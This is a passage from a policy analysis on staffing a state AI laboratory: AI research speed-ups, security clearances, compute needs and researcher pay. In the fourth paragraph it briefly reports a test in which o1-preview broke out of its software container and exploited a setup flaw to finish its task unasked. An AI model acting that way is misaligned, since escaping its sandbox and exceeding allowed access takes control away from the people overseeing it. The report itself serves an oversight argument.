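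The researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgment. McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap.

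In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The company as a whole sped up much less, and a standard formula suggests why:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If s is 12, a p of about 52 percent gives METR's overall speed-up of 1.9. Even if AI did that 52 percent instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 2.1, because people would still have to do the rest, such as choosing experiments and waiting for the results. The example is rough, since 12 was the highest estimate in the polls.

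Anthropic kept hiring quickly while Claude took over more of the work, so automation has not yet visibly reduced the company's need for people. A state laboratory might still use AI to replace researchers who could not get clearances. In the example with 1,000 technical staff, the 652 people cleared in the optimistic case would each have to do the work of about 1.5 people, and the 272 in the pessimistic case the work of about 3.7. If a 1.9-fold speed-up meant 1.9 times as much work per person, it would be enough only in the optimistic case. Private competitors would have similar tools and keep all their staff.

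AI systems doing research would not need visas or salaries, but the laboratory would need trusted people to watch them. Harris and Harris describe a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview found a mistake in the setup, broke out of its software container and used the mistake to complete its task, though nobody had told it to. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested on November 30 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If Congress applied that rule to a state laboratory, its researchers would have to work with an older model for two or three months after each new one.

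More automation would also require more computing, since AI systems that do research run on the same kinds of chips as their experiments. A state laboratory could spend less on salaries but would depend even more on Congress to pay for chips and power on time.

Allard thinks the last 50 or so researchers might keep their bargaining power indefinitely, because nobody knows whether AI can replace their judgment. Losing ten of them would do far more damage than losing ten people from a staff of 1,000. But the government could afford to pay so few people very well. Paying 50 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, about 3 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. Congress could also let the foreigners among them become citizens early, as it already does for up to five people a year.
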